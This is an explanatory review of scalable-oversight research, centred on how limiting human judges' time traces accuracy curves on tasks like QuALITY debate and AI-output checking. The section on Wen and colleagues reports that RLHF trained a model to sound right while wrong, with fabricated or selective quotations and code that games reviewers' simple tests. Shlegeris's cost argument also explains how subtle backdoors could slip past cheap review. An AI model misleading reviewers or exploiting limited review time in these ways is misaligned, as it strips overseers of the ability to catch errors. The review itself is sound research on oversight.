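# Varying judges' time limits to measure oversight across capability gaps

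## Why researchers limit a judge's time, and what a time curve looks like

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Developers train and check language models largely by having a person or another model, called the overseer or judge, decide whether an output is correct or acceptable. This works as long as judges can tell good outputs from bad ones, and it becomes less reliable as the system comes to know or do more than they can. The oversight gap is how far the system exceeds its judge on a given task.

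To learn how fast judging accuracy falls as the gap widens, researchers have to produce gaps of different sizes on purpose. One way is to change the time budget, meaning the time a judge may spend on one judgment. Plotting accuracy against that budget, while the task and the overseen model stay the same, gives a time curve. (The main alternative is a capability curve, which plots oversight success against the difference in ability between overseer and overseen model, usually in the Elo ratings familiar from chess.)

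### Hurried readers and unhurried ones

Any such experiment needs ground truth, an answer the experimenter can treat as correct when scoring the judge. But nobody has ground truth in the cases that worry people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked around this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* by using "sandwiching", a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. The experimenter picks a task on which the model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. Ordinary people then try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the results at the end.

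Experts are expensive, and researchers can't adjust how much they know. A time limit can create a similar capability gap using ordinary readers, who can supply the ground truth when they have plenty of time and serve as the less capable judge when they are rushed.

Researchers usually use QuALITY, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and are mostly science-fiction stories. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read each text in full and write questions with four possible answers. Two groups of readers then answered the questions. In the hurried group, five readers answered each question. They saw the question first, had 40 seconds with the text, which is enough to skim or search for a keyword, and then had 5 seconds to choose an answer after the text disappeared. The unhurried group read the whole text and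 answered all twenty questions on it, which took 50 to 60 minutes. The correct answer was decided by a majority vote of the unhurried readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous.

On half of the surviving questions, most of the time-limited readers answered incorrectly. These questions make up the HARD subset, which much of the later oversight work uses. When three new readers answered a sample of questions, their majority vote matched the ground truth 93.5% of the time overall and 89.1% on HARD questions.

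HARD questions were chosen because at most two of the five hurried readers got each one right in 45 seconds, so a new group with the same limit would probably score a little higher than those numbers. The ground truth is also imperfect. Three careful readers voting together disagreed with it on about one HARD question in nine, so a judge's accuracy may level off below 100% even with unlimited time, for reasons unrelated to the judge.

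Later experimenters used the same questions but changed how much access people had to the stories. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes with stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, and gave people a chat assistant to compensate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, allowed 90 seconds after piloting limits between 60 and 120 seconds. The same limit does not necessarily create the same gap for everyone. Bowman and colleagues tested five people on QuALITY. Without the assistant, four of them averaged 49% and the fifth scored 89%. They excluded the fifth from their results because the model could not help someone who was already that good.

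### Debate and consultancy

Many oversight experiments also put one or two advisers between the judge and the text. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) first set out debate, in which two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making statements, and a human judge decides who won. In the experiments, the debaters argue for opposing answers. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side tends to win. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge has to decide whether to believe the adviser.

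Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Their consultant argued for the wrong answer half of the time. This was meant to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, where a model may learn to sound right instead of being right. They created the capability gap by hiding the story from judges, who saw only the arguments and the short quotations the advisers chose to reveal. With human advisers, judges reached 84% accuracy in debate and 74% in consultancy.

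Time still matters here because each round could reveal up to 1.8% of an average story, so a debate that never ended would eventually show the judge the whole text and close the gap. Michael and colleagues therefore penalized judges for longer debates. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. One more round lowered the score about as much as finishing with 80% on the correct answer instead of 83%.

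### The cost of checking each action

That penalty has a counterpart in practice. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) considers an AI that takes a great many actions. People could eventually understand any one of them, but they don't have time to study each for that long. A developer therefore has to decide how much human labor to spend per action, and that amount determines how subtle a bad action must be to go unnoticed. Shlegeris thinks overseeing such an AI is a more central use of scalable oversight than the usual example, an AI so capable that nobody could understand what it was doing.

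In an example from the comments under the post, an AI writes a new software feature, tests it and submits the change. A reviewer must rate the work and decide whether it hides a vulnerability. The reviewer could check for one by going through the AI's entire record of work, which is reasonable for one change but would take far too long for ten thousand.

Shlegeris grants that the distinction disappears for sufficiently subtle actions, which would get past even a review that spent the AI project's entire budget. He puts less weight on those actions because he expects much of the risk to come from early transformative models that aren't that much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would get past the most expensive possible review, but very plausible that it would get past a review at the usual price. It is uncertain how much developers will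 usually spend on each review. If larger models turn out to learn from fewer examples, developers may prefer a few expensive judgments to many cheap ones, and each judge would get more time. Delay matters separately from cost, because an AI agent may sit idle while it waits for a reviewer.

He suggested research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, particularly in areas such as auditing code for backdoors (hidden flaws that let an attacker in). A time curve is about the simplest form that research could take. It would also test his premise that people would eventually understand an action. This is an empirical claim about how high a judge's accuracy can climb, and it could be true for code review but not for another task.

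### The speed-accuracy function

Psychologists have plotted accuracy against time for more than a century, mostly for decisions that take a second or less. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the first demonstration of the tradeoff in choices to 1911, when Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and sorted their answers by speed.

The procedure closest to a judge's time limit is the response deadline. An experimenter sets one limit for a whole block of trials, signals late answers with a tone or message, and then runs more blocks with other limits. Heitz's practical advice applies well to oversight. Three deadlines are enough to describe the curve mathematically, though many researchers use five to eight, and they should cover a wider range than the times people take when nobody rushes them. Very short deadlines lead people to guess, and very long ones have no effect.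 The order of the deadlines should vary so that the effects of practice aren't mistaken for the effects of time.

Accuracy in these experiments typically sits at chance for a moment, rises quickly and then flattens. A simple formula for that shape is

$$A(t) = c + (a - c)\left(1 - e^{-b(t-d)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > d$$

with accuracy equal to *c* at any earlier time. Here *c* is chance, which is 0.5 when the judge picks between two answers. The ceiling *a* is the accuracy a judge approaches as time grows without limit. The delay *d* is the time before the judge does any better than guessing. The rate *b* sets how quickly accuracy climbs after that: every further stretch of 1/*b* minutes removes about 63% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Baek and Park (2023), in *Bayesian adaptive method for estimating speed–accuracy tradeoff functions of multiple task conditions*, use this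 form for two-choice tasks, with *a* − *c* as a single parameter.

Plotting the share of correct answers is a simplification. The original work, which goes back to Wayne Wickelgren's 1977 review, usually plots d-prime, which measures how well a person separates two kinds of stimulus after allowing for any bias toward one response. A judge who accepts nearly everything will approve the correct outputs but still have a d-prime near zero. An exponential curve often fits d-prime well too, but a curve that is exactly exponential on one scale will not be exactly exponential on the other. Wickelgren did not insist on the exponential either. *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer* (Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues, 2014) quotes him as saying that it "should be taken solely as an example", and adds that real data sometimes leave the baseline more gradually than the formula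 allows.

Kliegl (1995), in *From Presentation Time to Processing Time*, offers an explanation for why extra time brings diminishing returns. It comes from memory experiments in which people linked words to places through mental images. New images come easily at first, but after a while the same ones keep recurring and add little. A judge rereading an argument plausibly also has fewer new thoughts as time goes on.

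*Time-Accuracy Data Analysis* (Cabrera and Simon, 1995) offers another explanation for the curve's shape. Each judgment might need some minimum time, which varies from trial to trial, and a person who gets less than that just guesses. Accuracy averaged over many trials would then rise smoothly with time, even though no single judgment improved gradually. This could describe a judge searching for one decisive sentence in a long story. Cabrera and Simon accept that the data alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, so a good fit to the formula gives little evidence of how judges use their time.

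### A limit is different from a choice

A time curve must plot judges' accuracy against the time limit the experimenter set. Any website can log how long judges chose to spend, but plotting accuracy against that time can produce a completely different curve.

Heitz shows how with a simulation of three deadlines, at 225, 325 and 425 milliseconds, with average accuracies of 50%, 70% and 90% respectively. Accuracy rose with longer deadlines, but within any one deadline it could fall, stay flat or rise with the time taken, depending only on whether wrong answers tended to be slower or faster than right ones. Judges' accuracy could easily fall with the time taken, because people spend longer on the questions they find hard and still get them wrong.

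Parrish and colleagues found no correlation between how long their judges took on average and how accurate they were. Median times ran from 54 to 69 seconds, well under the 90-second limit. The slower judges may have needed more time to do as well as the quicker ones, so the lack of correlation doesn't show that time was useless. Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to end a debate, and a third of the judges' mistakes came from ending it too early, either after a single round or right after switching sides.

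A time limit changes how much evidence people require before answering, as well as how long they have. In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, twenty-one people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, once with no time pressure and once with a heavy penalty for answering later than 1.4 seconds. Accuracy was 86.8% without the deadline and 77.8% with it. Under the deadline, the median answer came after 0.70 seconds, half the time allowed. Karşılar, Simen and colleagues (2014), in *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines*, explain why answering early can be sensible. As a deadline approaches, a person should settle for weaker evidence, and should start doing so earlier when unsure exactly when time will run out. A point on a judge's time curve therefore includes the effects of both the time available and the change in the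 judge's standards.

### Slower, or capped?

Suppose a judge choosing between two answers has *c* = 0.5, no delay, a ceiling of 0.9 and a rate of 0.5 per minute. After 2 minutes, the judge's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 75%. Two other judges are weaker, one with the same ceiling but half the rate, and the other with the same rate but a ceiling of 0.7.

| Time budget | Original judge | Half the rate | Ceiling of 0.7 |
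|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 65.7% | 58.8% | 57.9% |
| 2 minutes | 75.3% | 65.7% | 62.6% |
| 4 minutes | 84.6% | 75.3% | 67.3% |
| 8 minutes | 89.3% | 84.6% | 69.6% |
| 16 minutes | 90.0% | 89.3% | 70.0% |

The half-rate judge reaches 75% at 4 minutes and always needs exactly twice as long as the original judge. That extra time is the equivalent time. The judge with the lower ceiling never reaches 75%.

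At 1 minute, however, the two weaker judges are about one percentage point apart. A conventional statistical test would need roughly 40,000 judgments from each to tell them apart at that limit, compared with about 120 at 8 minutes. An experiment that uses only short limits can show that one judge is weaker than another without showing whether more time would help. The choice of formula can also hide the difference. Apart from *Global gain modulation*, many time-pressure studies fit whole curves. *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure* fits a curve whose ceiling is fixed at 100%, so the fit cannot show a lower ceiling.

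Psychologists have directly measured how much time different people need to perform equally well. Kliegl describes an experiment that adjusted the time per word until each person could recall about half of a 30-word list. Young adults needed an average of 1.84 seconds per word, and old adults needed 5.31. This ratio doesn't seem to hold across tasks. Kliegl, Mayr and Krampe (1994), in *Time-accuracy functions for determining process and person differences*, compared 20 young and 20 old adults over 17 sessions and found that complex tasks required a different slowing factor from simple ones.

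There is some evidence that people of different ability can differ only in how fast they work. Heitz reports an experiment he ran with Engle, in which people with high and low working-memory capacity had to name a letter surrounded by distracting ones, under deadlines from 200 to 700 milliseconds. Both groups started at chance and appeared to level off at the same accuracy, but the low-capacity group took longer to get there. However, everyone in that experiment already knew the letters. A judge who lacks a concept that an argument depends on may not understand the argument any better after rereading it many times. Norman and Bobrow made this distinction in 1975. The course handout *Resource Allocation Theory* summarizes it by saying that performance is resource-limited while more effort still improves it, and data-limited once the quality of the information holds it back.

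Shlegeris's cost argument is about resource-limited judges. It is a separate question whether a judge less capable than the AI system is merely slower, so that more time can make up the gap, or has a lower ceiling that more time can't raise. The answer may well differ from task to task.

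## Human judges given different time limits

To find out whether a weaker judge just needs more time or would stop improving however much time they had, an experimenter would need to give people the same questions under several time limits, including long ones. Debate researchers have mostly used a single limit. Parrish and colleagues are a partial exception, because they tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in the pilot for their single-turn debate experiment.

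### One to two minutes with a long story

One study tested whether written arguments help people who don't have time to read a story. Fourteen freelance writers read QuALITY stories in full. For each question, they wrote an argument of at most 500 characters for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, and backed it with one to three quotations, or snippets. The writers did not reply to one another, so this counts as a single turn of debate.

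Judges then had to choose between the two answers. In one condition, they had only the passage, which they could skim or search for words. A second condition added the snippets for both answers, and clicking a snippet took the judge to that place in the passage. The full version also included the arguments.

In the main study, 194 crowdworkers judged under the 90-second limit. They were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with snippets but no arguments. Accuracy varied with how the researchers had picked the wrong answer, from 62.5% to 70.2% with the passage alone, 72.3% to 74.0% with snippets, and 67.7% to 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

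The pilot used a smaller pool of 55 judges. In the first round, everyone had 60 seconds. Several judges felt this was too short to read the arguments, so in the second round half of the questions had a 90-second limit. In the third, half had 90 seconds and half had 120. Accuracy hardly changed with the time limit.

Parrish and colleagues describe the small changes in accuracy differently in two places. They write in their discussion that people were slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90, and in an appendix that accuracy rose most with longer limits when judges had only the passage. These could both be true if judges with snippets became slightly less accurate while judges without them improved. It would make sense for the passage-only judges to improve more, because another half minute lets them run another search, whereas snippets show judges the relevant lines immediately.

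The evidence for this apparently flat time curve is weak because other things changed as the limits grew longer from round to round. Workers in the main study improved by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten, so practice alone could have raised accuracy in the later rounds. The writers were also learning, since they could see how many judges each argument had persuaded. They earned five times as much for a judge who picked their wrong answer as for one who picked their right answer, so later arguments may have been more misleading. Comparing the two limits within a round avoids these problems, but the two halves of a round used different questions, and no round included both 60 and 120 seconds.

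The range of time limits was also very narrow for this task. At an ordinary pace, a judge could read about 3% to 7% of a QuALITY story in one minute and 7% to 13% in two. Careful readers eventually get most of these questions right, so accuracy must rise somewhere beyond two minutes. It may well rise in two stages. Searching for keywords could bring a quick gain that ends within a minute or so, and accuracy might not rise again until the judge has time to read properly. The simple exponential formula cannot represent a plateau between the two stages.

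The limit often made no difference to the judge. Even when judges had only the passage, which is when they took longest, the median judge in the main study stopped about 20 seconds before the limit. Raising the limit can't affect someone who would have stopped before the old one. If a quarter of judges used the extra time and each became eight points more accurate, the average would rise by two points.

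The pay gave workers little reason to spend longer on a task. They earned $0.15 per task plus $0.40 for a correct answer, so someone with 65% accuracy who spent 60 seconds on each task would average 41 cents a minute. To match that rate at 90 seconds per task, they would have to earn more than 61 cents per task, but even a worker who was always right could earn only 55. As long as more tasks were available, workers who took longer to be careful earned less for their time. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that 120 seconds may still have been so short that people rushed as they had at 60.

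### Five minutes per judgment

In the follow-up study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges much more time, five minutes for each judgment. They also had new writers rebut the existing arguments.

The researchers based that limit on a pilot in which 32 freelancers read the arguments and counter-arguments without a time limit, then had up to five minutes with the story. They kept the 16 most accurate freelancers. Three quarters of this group's first judgments took at most 101 seconds, and three quarters of their judgments with the story took at most 195 seconds. These add up to roughly five minutes, so the limit should rarely have forced anyone to hurry.

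Judges who saw snippets but no arguments were correct 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1%, and abstained on the rest. With arguments, judges were correct 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant. Counter-arguments didn't help either, and judges who had read them were correct 72.2% of the time. Judges without arguments also made a second judgment, with five more minutes and more snippets, and were again correct 74.8% of the time.

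One time limit isn't enough to plot a curve, but this result does rule out lack of reading time as the only reason the arguments failed in the single-turn debates. If it had been the only reason, the arguments should have helped here.

### Joining the QuALITY results into one curve

Many experiments use QuALITY with different time limits, but plotting them all on one chart may be misleading. The dataset's own check on hurried readers allowed 45 seconds, and the debate studies used limits of 90 seconds and five minutes. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) allowed three minutes, and Bowman and colleagues allowed five.

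Pang and colleagues don't give the hurried readers' average accuracy, but it can be worked out from the bonuses they paid. Each correct answer earned $0.20, and the average bonus for ten questions was $1.03, so the readers got about five out of ten right. (One of the ten questions was there to check that people were making an effort.) Given their results on each type of question, single-turn debate judges with the passage alone must have averaged between 65% and 69%.

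| Time | Study | Answer options | Help given | Correct | Rescaled for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | Pang and colleagues | 4 | None | About 52% | 35 |
| 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues, single-turn | 2 | None | About 67% | 34 |
| 3 minutes | Wen and colleagues, before the training they study | 2 | A model's answer and argument | 57% to 59% | 14 to 18 |
| 5 minutes | Bowman and colleagues | 4 | None | 49% | 32 |
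| 5 minutes | Parrish and colleagues, two-turn | 2 | Snippets | 75% | 58 |
| No limit | Pang and colleagues | 4 | None | 93.5% | 91 |

The raw percentages rise, fall twice and then rise again, partly because the number of options varies: guessing scores 25% with four options and 50% with two. The last column corrects for this by setting guessing to 0 and perfect accuracy to 100, and it counts each abstention in the two-turn study as a coin toss. The corrected scores still don't follow a steady trend as time increases. People with 45 seconds do about as well as people with 90 seconds or five minutes, and people with three minutes do worst.

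The correction also assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options. They probably don't, because researchers chose the wrong answers because they were tempting, and someone fooled by such an answer does worse than someone guessing at random. Wen and colleagues kept only the most popular of the three wrong options. In the single-turn study, a wrong answer qualified if at least three of five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the careful readers had named it the best distractor.

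A question's difficulty under one time limit also doesn't reliably carry over to another. With 90 seconds and only the passage, judges scored 70.2% when the wrong answer had qualified only by fooling hurried readers, and 62.5% when it had qualified only through the careful readers' votes. Parrish and colleagues expected the opposite and had no compelling explanation. They suggest that the extra time and smaller number of options may have made it much easier to search for answers to the first kind of question.

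The judges also differed between studies. The single-turn judges had passed a reading test, and the two-turn judges were the better-performing half of a pool of freelancers. The participant whom Bowman and colleagues excluded beat the others by 40 points with the same five minutes, a larger gap than any effect attributable to time in these studies. The bonus for a correct answer also varied, from 20 cents in the 45-second check to 40 cents in the single-turn study and $1.50 in the three-minute one.

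The unlimited-time point is not directly comparable with the other rows, because it is a majority vote of three readers, while the other rows average individual judgments. If the readers' mistakes were independent, the majority could be right 93.5% of the time even if each reader was right only about 85% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also set no time limit for its non-expert judges, according to Wen and colleagues. But these judges could not see the story, so their accuracy depended on what the debaters chose to tell them, and extra time would not have let them check the rest of it.

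### Ten or thirty minutes, with or without an assistant

A more recent experiment, *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), varied both people's time and their access to an LLM. The researchers asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the local water and offered to deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had to write an essay explaining whether they would accept the offer.

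Half the participants had 10 minutes and half had 30. In an early pilot, people without a limit took 20 minutes on average, so these limits fall on either side of the time people choose. Participants worked until the time ran out, which avoids the problem of judges leaving early.

Some participants had an AI assistant throughout, some had it only for the first or last third of their time, and some never had it. The assistant was a version of GPT-4o with all seven documents loaded. After writing the essay, participants rated each document's relevance, trustworthiness and stance. Essays gained points for valid arguments, references to documents and comments on the documents' trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors.

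| Access to the assistant | Essay score, 10 min | Essay score, 30 min | Trustworthiness ratings correct, 10 min | Trustworthiness ratings correct, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 35.6% | 39.0% |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 28.5% | 37.7% |

People evaluated the documents more accurately when they had more time. Averaged over all three kinds of rating, accuracy was 33% to 38% with 10 minutes and 40% to 46% with 30, and the effect of time was clearly significant. These scores are still low. On trustworthiness, people with continuous access got about a third right after 30 minutes, which is about what they would get by guessing among the three possible ratings. But participants could also answer that they didn't know or hadn't read a document, and both answers counted as wrong, so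 part of the gain from extra time may be that people got through more of the documents.

With 30 minutes, people with continuous access to the assistant judged trustworthiness significantly worse than people without it, by about ten points. Zhi and colleagues suggest that people with access relied on the assistant instead of forming their own view of the sources, but they advise caution because the effect of access was modest.

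The essay scores show why a time curve has to specify what help the judge has. Tripling the time more than doubled the score for people without the assistant, but added only 1.22 points for people with continuous access. People who had the assistant from the start were ahead at 10 minutes and behind at 30. The interaction between time and access was significant, although no two access conditions differed significantly on the essay at 30 minutes. An experimenter who tested only the 10-minute limit might conclude that the assistant helps, without learning that its advantage disappears with more time.

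*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports limited evidence of a similar interaction. Without time pressure, people were about equally accurate whether AI advice came before their own decision, after it, or in a mixture of the two, but under time pressure they were less accurate with the mixture.

Neither experiment can show where more time stops improving accuracy, because each used only two time limits. Accuracy might level off after 12 minutes or still be rising at 30. The council task is also not a close match for oversight, because people were judging documents with an assistant's help, not judging the assistant itself. In the researchers' own tests, the assistant never misrepresented a document.

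*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people judged AI output. The experiment tried to separate the effect of waiting for AI help from the effect of thinking first. The 398 participants each wrote an essay about the four-day working week. Some had no AI help, and others had a chatbot that would write text for them from the start. In the Engage-to-Unlock condition, the chatbot would discuss the topic but wouldn't write anything until the participant had stated a position and supported it. Each person in a time-matched group got the writing feature after the same number of minutes as someone in the Engage-to-Unlock group, regardless of what they had written by then.

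Each participant then judged eight AI-written passages on the same topic, without AI help. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. Average accuracy ranged from 61.6% to 66.4% across the four groups, and the differences were not significant. Overall, participants caught 779 of the 1,592 flawed passages, or just under half.

Engage-to-Unlock participants averaged 17.4 minutes on this, the time-matched group 20.3, and people who'd had the full chatbot from the start 22.2. So what people did before judging changed how long they took, without a detectable change in accuracy. The comparison with the time-matched group is imperfect because the researchers recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Also, 34 of its 94 members never received the writing feature before they submitted their essays, 14 of them because of a timer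 fault.

Su and colleagues' study can't provide points for a time curve, because the 20 minutes for judging was only a suggestion and participants finished when they liked. The study also reports accuracy divided by minutes spent, and the Engage-to-Unlock group scored higher on this than the full-chatbot group. That measure is a poor substitute for a curve, because someone who guessed on every passage and finished in two minutes would score 25 percentage points per minute, while the Engage-to-Unlock group scored roughly four.

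### Experiments with four or five limits

Two experiments outside the debate literature used enough time limits to trace a curve. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes one in which 47 crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class. For each student, they saw ten facts and an AI model's prediction. The researchers had told them the model was 85% accurate, but the predictions they saw during the test were right only 58.3% of the time.

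Each person completed blocks with 10, 15, 20 and 25 seconds per student, in random order. Nobody could move on until the time was up, which prevented the early finishing that had weakened the debate pilot. In eight of the 36 trials, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction, so the right answer was to disagree with the AI. People had learned enough in training to have a fair chance of noticing this.

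On the reversed predictions, people disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The upward trend was statistically significant but imprecise. Each person saw only two reversed predictions at each limit, and the 95% confidence interval for the total gain runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

In the other 28 trials, nobody interfered with the AI, and it was wrong on seven. People disagreed with it on only about one trial in ten, and extra time did not change that. Even if every disagreement had been over a wrong answer, people would have caught only about two fifths of these errors. Extra time helped when judges already knew enough to spot the mistake, but 25 seconds was no better than 10 when they knew no more than the AI.

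Time spent looking for more information doesn't necessarily reduce an AI's influence on the judge either. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) describes a far larger experiment, in which visitors to a public website judged whether images were real photographs or AI-generated. The main phase collected 539,749 responses from 37,568 people. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly assigned each new image a display time of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit. Unlike the debate studies, this experiment randomly assigned many time limits across a shared set of items, but participants judged where an output came from, not whether it was correct.

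People correctly identified 72% of AI-generated images after looking for one second, 77% after five, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty. Accuracy on real photographs rose from 72% to 77% and leveled off at about five seconds. Calling more images fake can't alone explain the improvement, because it would have lowered accuracy on the real photographs. If accuracy on photographs stayed at 77% from then on, d-prime rose from about 1.2 at one second to about 1.65 at twenty.

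An exponential curve with a ceiling of 82.5% and a rate of 0.16 per second passes through all four points for AI images. This is a weak test, because the curve has three adjustable numbers. The curve also fails at the beginning, because to start from 50% it would have to begin about six seconds before the image appeared. People seem to make most of their gain over 50% in a single glance and then improve much more slowly as they inspect the details, so one rate can't describe both stages.

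The ceiling depends partly on which images the researchers analyzed, and easier images would have raised it. They chose the most realistic of more than 3,000 generated pictures, then dropped any image that people identified correctly more than 90% of the time.

A smaller experiment suggests that people need much more time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people chose how long to look at each image, averaged 7.3 seconds, and were right 53.8% of the time. Quick answers were close to random, and correct answers exceeded the number the overall pattern would predict only after about 15 seconds. The paper concludes that beating chance takes deliberate inspection, yet visitors to the other website reached 72% after one second. The difference in images could explain much of the gap. Because people in the smaller experiment chose their own viewing times, the apparent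 benefit of looking longer may not come from the time itself.

The random limits on the larger website showed which errors take time to find. Some AI images contain anatomical errors, such as extra fingers, and some have a waxy or overly cinematic style. Others contain objects that couldn't work, such as a tennis racket with slack strings. Going from one second to unlimited time improved detection by 18% for images with impossible objects and by 11% for each of the other two kinds. After one second, 44% of people identified one image as fake, and after twenty seconds, 82% did. Across all the AI images, 43% fooled at least half of their viewers after one second. That share fell to 17% at twenty seconds and stayed there with unlimited time.

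## Fixed time limits when the model becomes more persuasive

Most of the experiments above varied how much time people had and kept the AI's outputs the same. Wen and colleagues instead fixed the time limit and tested how well people judged a model before and after training that rewarded it for winning approval.

The training was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to make language models more useful. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen and colleagues suspected that this could teach a model to sound right when it is wrong, as consultancy was designed to imitate.

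### More convincing errors in the same three minutes

Thirty-five reviewers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged answers to QuALITY questions. They saw the story, two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could write and run tests. The reviewers didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

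The reward for code was based on how people review programs. In a pilot, reviewers had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem. For QuALITY, Wen and colleagues trained two versions, one on people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers.

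| Task and source of the reward | Time limit | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Reviewers' accuracy before | Reviewers' accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgments of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% | 57.1% | 41.5% |
| QuALITY, general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Code, two easiest tests | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% | 68.7% | 54.3% |

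The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, while the models' correctness barely improved. In the first setup, reviewers ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

Wen and colleagues calculated false positive rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems it failed. There were only about 100 such problems per setup, but between 71% and 90% of reviewers, depending on the setup, made more mistakes after the training.

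The reviewers worked at least as hard after the model was trained as before. On QuALITY they used the full three minutes with both versions. On code they averaged 540 seconds before training and 558 after, and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained versions on true correctness instead of approval, the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed reward caused most of the increase seen with approval training.

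A time curve therefore applies only to the model version it was measured on. If a developer worked out how much time reviewers need and then trained the model to win their approval, the old curve would probably overstate how many errors the reviewers catch.

### How much more time would reviewers have needed?

Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so nobody knows how many extra minutes would have restored the reviewers' accuracy. The number probably depends on the kind of error. Some of the trained model's arguments contained invented quotations, which a reviewer could expose by searching the story. Others contained real but selective quotations or subtly flawed reasoning, which a reviewer would have to read carefully to catch.

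Extra time might do little to help a code reviewer who relies on simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests a reviewer wrote, while the original model's usually failed the first. In one case, the original program passed 58% of the full test set and the trained one 27%, but only the trained one passed every test the reviewer wrote. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which pushed reviewers toward testing.

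A hypothetical calculation shows why a single time limit can't reveal whether a more persuasive model slows reviewers down or lowers the share of wrong answers they can ever catch. Suppose reviewers accept everything at first, then catch more wrong answers over time along the exponential curve described earlier, with no delay and a ceiling of 90% for the original model. In the first QuALITY setup, reviewers caught 59.0% of wrong answers at three minutes before the model's training and 34.9% after it. If training only slowed them down, they would need about 6.5 minutes to get back to 59%. If it only lowered their ceiling, the new ceiling would be about 53%, and they would never get back to 59%. At ten minutes, they would catch 72% in the first case and 52% in the second, so testing one more time limit could have distinguished the two.

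Giving the raters more time during training might not have prevented the problem either. The first QuALITY reward was based on judgments from the untimed non-expert judges mentioned earlier, who couldn't see the story. A model trained on their approval still became much better at misleading people who could see the story.

### Accuracy can rise without oversight

Overall accuracy can hide this kind of failure, and can even improve while oversight gets worse. Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone on both QuALITY and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. They also beat their own unassisted scores by up to 36 points.

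Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found that, on MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they didn't. They were most accurate when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. This strategy would be more accurate than either the person or the assistant alone, even if no one checked the assistant's reasoning.

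The evidence for this is indirect. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, so longer conversations would be correlated with wrong answers under almost any strategy. Deference also can't explain much of the QuALITY result, because people who have five minutes and haven't read the story rarely know the answer already. On the QuALITY questions, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy.

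Even so, deference is a serious problem for any experiment that reports only overall accuracy. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 questions and accepts whatever the AI says about the other 600. As the AI improves, it makes fewer mistakes on the questions the judge knows, so a larger share of its remaining mistakes are on questions where the judge can't detect them.

| AI's own accuracy | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs the judge catches | Judge's overall accuracy | Share of wrong outputs caught |
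|---|---|---|---|---|
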